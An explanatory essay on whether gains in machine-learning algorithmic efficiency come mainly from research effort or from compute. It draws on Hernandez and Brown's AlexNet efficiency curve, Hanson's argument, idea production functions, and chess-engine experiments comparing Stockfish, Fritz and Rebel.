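# Research effort or compute: what efficiency-over-time curves can show about the source of algorithmic progress in machine learning

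## What an efficiency curve measures, and the two explanations for its rise

In machine learning, programs acquire a skill by adjusting themselves to examples. This adjustment, called training, uses computing power ("compute"), which researchers count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers). Researchers have kept finding ways to train a model of the same quality with less compute. An efficiency-over-time curve plots the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance against the date. People usually describe the curve as rising because algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of this amount, rises as the amount falls.

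The dispute is over why the efficiency curve rises. One explanation is that researchers accumulate good ideas as they put in more years of work. The other is that their computing power has kept growing, and they would have found much less without that growth.

### Drawing the curve

Hernandez and Brown (2020) drew the standard early example of an efficiency curve in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They fixed the performance level at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, reaches this level at the end of its training. Hernandez and Brown then took 15 later architectures, trained most of them afresh from open-source code, and counted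 how many passes through the photographs each needed to match AlexNet. Multiplying the number of passes by the number of photographs and the operations per photograph gives the compute each one used.

Only the record-holders shape the curve:

| Architecture | Year | Passes through the data | Billion operations per image | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
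| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

AlexNet's 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations multiply to 69.3, and EfficientNet's 4 passes at 0.39 billion multiply to 1.56, so AlexNet used about 44 times as much compute. The table leaves out some well-known networks. VGG-11 ended up much more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50 also ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to reach that level, so neither network changes this curve.

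A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, and Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time at 16 months. Moore's law, taken here to mean that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

The 44-fold gain is sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the later networks' learning rate, which barely changed final accuracy but often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. But the doubling time stayed almost the same, at 17 months, when they used ResNet-50's accuracy as the target instead of AlexNet's.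 Efficiency rose faster in machine translation, where a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Recent estimates for language models are faster still and very uncertain. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

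The curve also leaves out efficiency gains made before the fixed performance level was first reached. It doesn't show how much compute AlexNet saved over its predecessors, and Hernandez and Brown suspect that first-time achievements of this kind might represent a hundredfold gain or more. The vertical axis counts only the final training run. EfficientNet's designers attributed much of its performance to architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries out many designs, but the factor of 44 excludes the compute used in those trials.

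### Effective compute and the inputs to research

*Effective compute* is the amount of compute the old algorithm would need to get the same result as the new one. It equals A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the physical compute used to train a model. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on the AlexNet task grew 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

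Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper speculative, with reason, because the multiplication applies a saving measured at AlexNet's modest scale to the largest runs of 2018. Some changes to an algorithm save a larger factor of compute when the training run is larger (*scale-dependent improvements*). Where these matter, A depends on scale, so there is no single value to multiply by. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was more likely too low than too high.

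Effective compute is an output of research. *Research effort*, an input, is the labour, human or AI, that goes into finding better algorithms, measured per year. *Cumulative research effort* is the total up to a given date. If 100 people work on algorithms for three years and 200 people for the next two, research effort doubles to 200 person-years per year, and cumulative research effort reaches 700 person-years. The total matters because ideas remain useful after they are discovered. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, cut the operations needed to train one image classifier by a factor of 14, and later designers continued to use it. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network failed to learn.

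The other input is compute, which comes in two kinds. *Training compute* is used to train the model whose performance is plotted, and *experimental compute* is used to test ideas beforehand. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work.

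### More thinking, or more computing

On the research-effort explanation, people think and tinker, and every further year of this adds ideas. They need computers, but computers are not the scarce thing. Hernandez and Brown lean this way in passing: private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought it likely that growing investment had helped to keep algorithmic progress going. (Startups spend money on chips as well as on salaries, so the figure is a loose proxy for labour.)

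In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) gives this view some more direct support. He estimated how much compute went into developing each innovation in a catalogue, and found that half could have been developed under a strict cap of either eight H100s (high-end AI chips) or the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. But this figure counts each innovation equally, so the other half could still account for most of the compute saved.

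The version of the compute explanation that later writers cite comes from a 2013 post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are too expensive to explore. Better hardware lets people try more of them, and a few turn out to beat the best existing method. On this view, the input that matters is experimental compute. Testimony from AI companies is consistent with this explanation. The Epoch AI newsletter post cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. If so, researchers cannot tell the good ideas from the bad without running large, costly tests.

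Hanson later suggested another way that hardware could drive algorithmic progress. People may already know of better algorithms but not use them, because their high overhead outweighs their benefits on small machines. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000 × n. On a computer that can manage a million steps, both methods reach n = 1,000, so there is no reason to switch. On a computer a hundred times faster, the old method reaches n = 10,000 and the new one reaches 100,000. At that larger size, the old method would need ten billion steps and the new one a hundred million, so the field would record a hundredfold algorithmic gain, even though the new method could have been known all along. The relevant compute in this explanation is training compute, on which the algorithm finally runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes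 a modern version of this argument, suggesting that gains in language-model training may need ever more compute to be realised.

The overhead route does not explain the AlexNet curve well. Every later record-holder reached the target with less compute than AlexNet used in 2012, so the machines of 2012 could have performed enough operations to run all of them. If compute explains that curve, it must do so mainly through experiments. Overhead is a more plausible explanation when the performance level is near the frontier, or when someone extrapolates a saving to very large runs.

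### Hanson's coincidence

Hanson suspected hardware because algorithms had improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two by his reading. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other widely useful thing had matched. It was surprising that both had improved so fast and at about the same rate, because huge companies build hardware through tightly coordinated internal research, whereas algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

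Hanson's examples came from a survey then in preparation. On one production-planning problem, processors became about 1,000 times faster over 15 years while algorithms improved by a factor of 43,000. These factors are far apart, but his claim concerns growth rates, so the relevant comparison is between orders of magnitude, 3 for hardware and 4.6 for algorithms. The figures were 4 and 6 for sparse linear systems, and 7 and 10 for simulations of many bodies moving under mutual forces. In each case algorithms improved about one and a half times as fast as hardware. The AlexNet curve, published seven years later, shows a similar ratio, with five and a half doublings against Moore's law's three and a half.

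Something, Hanson argued, must drive both, and he went through four candidates:

- Both are digital technologies, which lend themselves to formal reasoning. But plenty of other digital technologies have not grown nearly as fast.
- Both kinds of expert use software, so better software might speed up both. The usual accounts of the two fields give this little weight.
- Algorithms might secretly drive hardware, each new generation of chips depending on new algorithms. This was not the story he had heard.
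- Hardware might drive algorithms, which at least roughly fitted what he had heard about how people design them.

This is a fairly quick argument by elimination, which Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* restates more carefully. Algorithmic progress could come from theoretical insights that people adopt at once, from insights that have to wait for scale, or from experimentation. The first source gives no reason for algorithms to improve at the same rate as hardware, but the other two do, because hardware ultimately sets their pace. The essay recommends accepting this conclusion only tentatively. A cause outside computing, such as the speed at which researchers learn from one another, might also explain the match, but we would then expect many other technologies to have kept pace with hardware too.

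Algorithmic gains match hardware gains only roughly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the finished version of the survey Hanson drew on, Grace (2013) found algorithmic gains roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, whereas Hanson's examples improved faster than hardware. The rates also varied widely. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. In competitions for solving logical satisfiability puzzles, performance rose by only 5 to 15% a year, compared with about 41% a year for a two-year doubling. Grace also warns that people tend to write about problems where progress was fast, and that several of her cases were chosen after the fact. For chess and Go, the estimates of hardware's share of progress were noisy.

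For neural networks, efficiency improved roughly as fast as the price of computation fell. But between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about 18 times, while efficiency on the AlexNet task doubled fewer than five times. So if compute drove the efficiency gains, efficiency either responded weakly to compute or responded to something other than the size of the largest runs. The rough match with price is a decent reason to take the compute explanation seriously, but it is too loose to support much more than that.

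### What hangs on the answer

Growth in compute shows no sign of stopping. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. But power supply, money or regulation could eventually limit that growth. If compute stopped growing, the effect on algorithmic progress would depend on what drives the efficiency curve. If research effort drives it, algorithmic efficiency would keep rising for as long as people kept working, and frontier models would keep improving on the same chips. If experiments drive it, progress would slow but not stop, because a fixed stock of chips can still run new experiments every year. OpenAI's post on the AlexNet result also points out that efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments for the same money. If overhead is the main explanation, the gains would run out once everyone had adopted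 the known algorithms that improve efficiency at the scale where compute stopped.

Forecasts differ accordingly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the view that growth in compute arguably drives the trend in the length of software tasks AI systems can complete. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, the paper forecasts that systems able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies improvements to language models by whether they depend on compute, and predicts that hardware restrictions will slow progress but not prevent all of it. Hanson, who expected algorithmic progress to slow along with hardware progress, concluded that public money should subsidise hardware research because algorithmic progress would follow anyway.

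Now suppose the reverse, that research labour became abundant while compute did not, as would happen if AI systems learned to do AI research. The key quantity is then the *returns to research*, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore multiplies A by 2^r. In the simplest models, where effort is the only input, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if r is above 1, because the AI systems doing the research improve their own algorithms faster than further improvements get harder to find. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

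If compute drives progress, a million new AI researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same machines. The newsletter post from Epoch AI adds that existing models of such an acceleration include either research effort alone or effort and experimental compute. To its author's knowledge, none treats growth in training compute as a source of measured efficiency gains. Past gains from larger training runs would then be counted as returns to effort, and estimates of r would be too high. The author leans against a runaway acceleration for this reason, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a single year.

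## Why the curve alone cannot separate the two

An efficiency curve shows how fast algorithms improved, but explaining why also requires an account of how research inputs turn into better algorithms. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study productivity in whole economies and which people who study AI progress have since adopted. The equation can produce the same curve whether labour or compute caused the progress.

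### The idea production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the equation, which economists call an idea production function, like this:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- K is experimental compute and L is labour, each as an amount per year.
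- F combines the two into a single quantity of research input. Doubling both K and L doubles F. The effect of doubling only one of them depends on how easily labour and compute replace each other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ.
- λ stands for the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the research input brings improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it brings them only 1.4 times as fast, because some teams duplicate what others are doing.
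- φ stands for the effect of past progress on new progress, including whether ideas get harder to find.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ, which makes the meaning of φ clearer. If φ is 1, the same people and machines achieve the same percentage gain every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. At φ = 0.5, for example, the same inputs produce percentage gains only a tenth as large once A has risen a hundredfold. If φ is above 1, each advance makes the next one easier, and progress speeds up even with a constant staff and stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu find φ above 1 fairly implausible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that φ is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

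Now suppose that the efficiency curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so that the growth rate is constant. With φ below 1, the rise in A keeps pulling the growth rate down, and F has to grow fast enough to hold it up. The two effects balance when

growth rate of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of F.

If research effort is the only input, the returns to research, r, equal λ/(1 − φ). A straight curve can determine at most this fraction, not λ and φ separately. For example, the fraction is 1 when λ is 1 and φ is 0, and also when both are 0.5. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology has no natural units, so growth rates determine only ratios of the parameters.

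### Many exponents, one line

Suppose that efficiency triples every year while labour doubles and experimental compute quadruples. Suppose also that F is a product of powers of K and L, which is a common simple choice. In the long run, A then rises in proportion to L^a × K^b, where a is the exponent on labour and b the exponent on compute. To match the yearly growth, the exponents have to satisfy

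2^a × 4^b = 3.

If labour explains all the progress, b is 0 and a is 1.58, because 2^1.58 is about 3. If compute explains all of it, a is 0 and b is 0.79, because 4^0.79 is also about 3. Every mixture with a + 2b = 1.58 also fits the data exactly, so no statistical test could distinguish between these explanations. Statisticians call this collinearity.

The choice matters as soon as the inputs stop moving together. Suppose that experimental compute stops growing while labour goes on doubling. If λ is 1 and both inputs had grown steadily for many years beforehand, the equation gives these yearly gains in efficiency:

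| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Before the freeze | First year after | Fifth year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0 | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 3× | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| 0 | 0.79 | 3× | 2× | 1.2× |

Even if all progress is attributed to compute, it slows without stopping, because each year's experiments add a smaller percentage to the total. The predicted effect of AI systems taking over the research also depends on the labour exponent. An exponent of 1.58 puts r above 1, the threshold for acceleration, whereas an exponent of 0 means that additional researchers contribute nothing.

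If yearly research effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort soon grows at the same rate, so the two leave the same trace. Suppose effort starts at one unit and doubles every year. The yearly amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. The total is always one unit short of twice the latest yearly amount, so after a few years it doubles annually too. The same holds in continuous time, where cumulative effort equals current effort divided by its growth rate. On a logarithmic plot, cumulative effort, current effort and compute are therefore all straight lines, as is anything else that grows at a steady rate. A regression of log efficiency on the date alone would fit just as well, which is consistent with the view that progress mostly takes time because each result has to wait for the one before.

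Recent growth rates are, if anything, less informative than the ones in this example. Cunningham and colleagues use the same growth factor, about three a year, for staff at leading AI companies, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency. When labour and compute grow at the same rate, any weighted average of them also grows at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore calculate an overall return of 1 without knowing the weight of each input, but they cannot infer the weights from these growth rates. Tadepalli gets a similar figure, 1.07, for a somewhat different measure of efficiency, by counting staff as the only research input. This attributes any contribution from experimental compute to labour, and Tadepalli notes that the model does not cover bottlenecks in experimental compute.

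*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) warns about omissions like this one. An analyst who explains software efficiency by the number of researchers may miss the growing computing power behind their experiments. Even the number of researchers depends on who is counted. For chess programs, it could include only the few people who work on the best engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Narrow groups often grow much faster because they start out small. In the worked example, if labour meant a wider field that grew by 30% a year instead of doubling, the exponent on labour alone would have to be 4.2 instead of 1.58.

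Real series are never perfectly straight, so their bends might help separate compute from labour. If compute growth slowed for a year and labour growth did not, a matching bend in the efficiency curve would be evidence for compute. The bend should also appear quickly. After input growth changes, the equation implies that efficiency growth closes half the gap to its new steady rate in roughly the doubling time of research input divided by λ. This takes six months if compute is the only input, quadruples every year and loses nothing to parallel work. But seeing such a bend requires frequent, accurate measurements, and the AlexNet curve has six record-holders in seven years. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research input should at least explain progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which inputs have no effect. They report that in practice, often no available measure meets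 this standard.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, argued in a 2021 online discussion that if compute and labour had been perfectly correlated, we could not tell from their histories which contributed more at the margin. He still thought hardware deserved more of the credit, because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few, and plausible ways of dividing up the progress favoured compute.

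An input's contribution is its growth multiplied by its exponent, so the difference in growth is not enough to divide the credit. In the worked example, compute doubles twice a year and labour once, so with equal exponents compute gets two-thirds of the credit. If labour's exponent were four times compute's, labour would get two-thirds. Another participant in the discussion objected that labour determines the rate of progress on algorithms, so holding labour constant does not hold algorithms constant. This is also true in the equation, where a field with a constant number of researchers still accumulates ideas, and slow growth in labour doesn't mean that labour did little.

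### When progress pays for the compute

Causation can also run from algorithmic progress to its inputs, because better algorithms attract money that buys compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models, where more capable AI systems bring in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips, which help produce more capable systems. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies.

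In an extreme case, only human thought would improve algorithms, and each time efficiency tripled, investors would be impressed enough to pay for four times as much compute. The resulting data would be identical to those in the worked example. A regression of efficiency on compute would give an exponent of 0.79, the same as if compute had caused all the progress.

When everything grows exponentially, the curve cannot show whether compute or efficiency rose first, which would otherwise help identify the cause. A company might buy chips in one year, run experiments on them in the next, and use the resulting method in a released model a year later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves such delays out of its model for simplicity, while accepting that they must exist. If compute quadruples every year, the compute of two years earlier is always a sixteenth of the current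 amount. Efficiency therefore follows the compute of two years ago as closely as it follows today's, and only the constant θ changes. It follows the compute of two years later just as closely, which is the pattern to expect if algorithms improve first and the chips arrive afterwards.

Even a clear order of events could mislead, because investors look ahead. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their spending largely from outside investment rather than current revenue. Investors may pay for chips in 2023 because they expect better algorithms in 2025. The chips then come first, even though the expected algorithms led to the purchase.

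A third possibility is that something else drives both labour and compute. A large funding round pays for salaries as well as chips, so the two rise together. Even if only one of them matters for research, the other will still track the efficiency curve closely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* considers it plausible that growth in labour would slow alongside growth in compute, because the same forces drive both. Growing enthusiasm for AI might also bring in academics, free software tools and better data, which could improve algorithms without adding to a company's headcount or stock of chips.

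Whitfill and Wu list problems of this kind among the limitations of their estimates. Companies consider their research prospects when they decide how many people to hire and how many chips to rent. These choices are not random, so a company with more compute may differ from one with less in many other ways.

### Compute for discovery and compute for use

Compute might drive progress through experiments or through larger training runs. An analyst can look for the effect of larger training runs by drawing the efficiency curve in two ways.

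A curve at fixed training compute shows how much compute each year's newest algorithm saves over an older reference algorithm in a training run of a chosen size, say 10^18 operations. A curve that follows the largest runs shows the saving for each year's biggest model. That saving is the estimated compute the reference algorithm would have needed to match the model, divided by the compute the model actually used.

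Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from a research organisation, describes what to expect. If improvements save the same factor at every scale, the two curves rise together. If savings grow with scale, the curve that follows the largest runs rises faster, because each increase in training compute makes earlier discoveries more valuable. In their purest forms, the explanations predict the following:

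| What drives progress | Savings at fixed training compute | Savings along the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort, with equal savings at every scale | Keep rising | Rise at the same rate |
| Experimental compute, with equal savings at every scale | Keep rising | Rise at the same rate |
| Training compute, which makes known methods worthwhile | Level off once everyone uses the best method for that size | Keep rising as runs grow |

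A gap between the curves is therefore evidence about training compute, but it doesn't help distinguish research effort from experimental compute, because those two explanations make the same predictions in both columns.

This makes it easy to misread a curve at fixed training compute. Suppose a large company does thousands of compute-intensive test runs and finds a better way to set the learning rate. A student then uses the finding to train a small model with half the compute. The saving appears on the curve as if it required no additional compute, but the company may have needed a great deal to make the discovery. If everyone's experimental compute had stayed at an earlier level, the finding might not exist.

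The same caution applies to actual numbers. Drawing on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Forethought reports a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 when the comparison follows the growth in training runs, but only a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10^18 operations. These are about 14.4 and 7.3 doublings, so roughly half the progress remains when training compute stays fixed. That half comes almost entirely from the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer. We can't credit it to research effort on this evidence, because the Transformer's savings in a small run don't show how much experimental compute its inventors needed, or whether anyone would have found it with the machines of ten years earlier.

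Compute's contribution could also be smaller than the half that disappears at fixed training compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because their training runs were growing. They had little reason to look for methods they could not use, and no means of testing them. If compute had stayed fixed, more of them might have worked on making small runs efficient, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. The 155-fold gain is what a small run got from research aimed largely at bigger ones, and a field that aimed at small runs might have achieved more.

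The same paper shows why this matters with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T grows too. If every good idea were like this, any number of researchers with fixed compute would soon run out of useful improvements. The limit is much less strict if they can look for other kinds of ideas instead.

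Discovery and use are also hard to separate because larger training runs make some good ideas easier to recognise. If a new method saves 10% of the compute in a small test, the advantage could come from lucky settings. If it saves a factor of ten in a large test, even a clumsy version will beat a carefully tuned rival. Forethought therefore argues that more compute may improve researchers' judgement as well as allow more experiments. If so, researchers would find scale-dependent improvements sooner as training runs grew, even if the number of experiments stayed the same.

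A commenter on *revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection to what they call time-travel comparisons. These estimate how much compute a modern algorithm would have saved if it had been available at an earlier date. The commenter accepts that the comparisons are useful for forecasting but denies that they are causal models of research. They take the modern algorithm as given, so they leave out any way faster hardware helped people find it.

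### Evidence that could break the tie

In the 2021 discussion, Shulman listed several kinds of evidence, beyond matching one trend to another, that could help answer the question. Each addresses a different part of the problem.

Researchers can run old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware, as people had recently done with chess. This separates the age of a program from the speed of its machine, which are always linked in the historical record. Such experiments measure how much hardware and software each contribute to performance, but they don't explain how the software was discovered. Shulman also mentioned scaling experiments, in which researchers train models of many sizes. These can show whether an algorithm's compute savings depend on the size of the training run.

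He also pointed to data that Tamay Besiroglu had collected on how well compute and labour predict results in individual papers and subfields. Projects from the same year can differ widely in both inputs, so comparing them does not rely on two smooth trends. Funding can still confound the comparison, because a well-funded group may have both better researchers and more chips.

Sudden changes in hardware come closest to an experiment on the causes of progress. Shulman's first example was the end of Dennard scaling, the long period in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, letting chips run faster. The second was the arrival of tools for doing general calculations on graphics chips, which were designed for video games. Better machine-learning algorithms did not cause either event, so reverse causation is much less of a concern.

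Overall, Shulman judged that both hardware and software had contributed to the improvement, but that hardware had contributed more orders of magnitude. He thought the case for hardware was stronger still if it also got credit for the software advances it had made possible. Events such as the arrival of general-purpose graphics chips provide direct evidence about those advances, but there have been few such events, and they changed more than the amount of compute. Graphics chips sped up some kinds of algorithm far more than others, so they also changed which ideas were worth pursuing.

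## Running old and new programs on each other's hardware: the chess experiments

Chess programs, or engines, allow the kind of swap that Shulman mentioned. A programmer can imitate an old computer by limiting the number of positions a modern engine examines. Chess also has a long history, and people have used a single measure of skill, the Elo rating, throughout it.

In these experiments, compute means the work an engine does to choose its moves, usually measured in positions examined per move. It is neither training compute nor experimental compute, but like training compute, it goes into using an algorithm rather than discovering one.

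Only differences between Elo ratings have a meaning. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points, with a draw worth half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 therefore brings 76% of the points, a lead of 400 brings 91%, and a lead of 800 brings 99%.

### Two matches instead of one

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would divide chess progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was already enough to separate software from hardware, but that it was hard to find out how much adaptation contributed.

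The experiment takes a leading engine from each of two eras, together with a typical computer of its time, and asks two questions:

- If the old engine runs on its own old computer, how little compute does the new engine need to match it?
- If the new engine runs on its own new computer, how much compute does the old engine need to match it?

Christiano illustrated this with made-up numbers. The new engine might need only 1% of the old computer's power to match the old level of play, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new level. Better software would then reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 at the old level and 10,000 at the new level.

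The match on the old computer measures improvement at the task the old engine's designers were working on. They tuned their engine for that machine, so a newer engine can win there only by playing better on slow hardware. The result may even understate progress, because few people still write engines for slow machines. On the new computer, the old engine has to reach a level its designers never aimed for, using more compute than they could test. The measured reduction in compute there includes both the general improvement and any improvements that help only on fast machines. In Christiano's illustration, adaptation to hardware accounts for the extra factor of 100. Improvements to chess engines can therefore depend on scale too, and the choice of reference algorithm raises a similar problem for neural networks.

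Ordinary estimates of software progress compare engines at one level of play or on one machine. That level usually lies between the two extremes, so the estimated compute saving does too, and it changes with the evaluator's choice of machine.

Christiano suggested using Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, as the old engine and a recent version of Stockfish, a free engine with many volunteer developers, as the new one. He wanted the new engine to have no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted to exclude opening books, tables of solved endgames and rules learned from huge numbers of games if producing them took more compute than the old engine's makers could have obtained.

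### Eight years of Stockfish

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run an experiment similar to the old-computer match. He restricted the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, could examine. Its rating fell to 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, when it was limited to about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. IBM used a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms reduced the compute needed by two to three orders of magnitude, although the advantage shrank on the slowest machines, where no algorithm can do much.

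These dates depend on how one estimates the chess speed of old processors. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used measurements of Stockfish's own speed on old chips instead of general speed ratings. With these measurements, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997 rather than 1994. Engines available at the time reached that level on home computers in about 2006.

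For the reverse match, Hippke (2021) compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021 in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with a range of 30 to 35. Christiano then asked how far the newer version had to slow down to match the older one. Hippke set Stockfish 3 to 10 million positions per move, and Stockfish 13 needed about 375,000, a factor of 27. The two factors are close, so there is little sign that Stockfish became adapted to bigger computers over these eight years. But the second figure comes from only ten games.

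Hippke then estimated how much hardware had contributed. A good processor for under $1,000 could run Stockfish at 10 million positions per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, roughly eight times as many. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 189 Elo of the gap to Stockfish 13.

The size of that gap depends on which engines play each other. CCRL, a rating list based on games among many engines, put the two versions 379 points apart. The Stockfish team's own tests, which pit new versions against old ones, put them 631 points apart. Self-play exaggerates improvement, probably because a small refinement matters more against an otherwise identical opponent. Dividing 189 by each gap gives 50% and 30%, and Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

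These percentages probably overstate compute's share. The CCRL list rates engines at the speed of one reference machine, so the 379 points exclude the gain from hardware. Going from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 processor would add about 379 points from software and 189 from hardware, making hardware's share a third. Using the self-play gap of 631 points instead, hardware's share would be 23%.

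Christiano hoped to rely less on Elo by asking directly how much compute it takes to make two engines equally strong, and that works well here. The hardware gain is a factor of 8, or three doublings, and the software gain is a factor of 32, or five doublings, so hardware gets three-eighths of the credit. This calculation doesn't depend on which rating list is right.

The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed without showing that longer games would give similar results. A post in *SMP SF Formula*, a thread on the chess forum TalkChess, offers a partial check by quoting a 1,000-game test by the Stockfish project in which eight times the thinking time added 218 Elo, give or take 16. Those games were longer, but they were also self-play, which plausibly explains why the gain was somewhat larger than Hippke's 189.

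### A twenty-five-year gap

Hippke also tested Rebel 6, a strong engine from the mid-1990s. It was so much weaker than Stockfish 13 that he had to rent a server to measure the difference. With equal compute, the two engines played 1,911 games, of which Rebel drew 18 and won none. This implies a gap of 941 Elo, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 at that speed, which puts Rebel at 2,689 on modern hardware. Rebel's rating on a 1994 computer was 2,415, so about 200 times more compute added 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on the new one was 1,215 points, of which compute accounts for 23% and algorithms for 77%.

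The 63-point margin of error covers only uncertainty in the match result. The ratings of 2,415 and 3,630 come from different lists, decades apart, and a 100-point error in the older rating would change compute's share to 16% or 28%, depending on the direction of the error.

The division also depends on which engine receives the new hardware. The calculation above upgrades Rebel's computer first and then replaces the software. If modern software were installed on the 1994 computer first, Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8 suggest that the hardware upgrade would then add between 325 and 500 points. Compute would get 27 to 41% of the same 1,215 points. Neither order is more correct, because part of the improvement comes from combining the new software with the new machine.

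### Why the level of play changes the answer

Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to compare Fritz with Stockfish 8. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship on about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute, while a team with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Hardware therefore looks more important, even though, according to Christiano, investment in software had grown much faster. But modern software matters more for playing at the level of 2015, because old algorithms could hardly reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

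The reversal happens because only the software saving changes with playing strength. If a computation costs a thousandth of what it used to, the hardware saving is a factor of 1,000 for weak and strong play alike. The software saving depends on how much more compute the old engine needs than the new one to reach the same strength, and that ratio grows once the old engine stops benefiting much from extra compute.

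An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. The old engine plays at 2,400 with one unit of compute. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points, and each later one adds half as many as the one before, so the engine never reaches 2,800. The new engine needs only a fiftieth of a unit to play at 2,400, and it gains 200 points from every tenfold increase in this range.

| Target rating | Old engine needs | New engine needs | Software saving |
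|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 | 0.02 | 50× |
| 2,600 | 10 | 0.2 | 50× |
| 2,700 | 100 | 0.63 | 158× |
| 2,750 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 890× |
| 2,775 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 6,700× |
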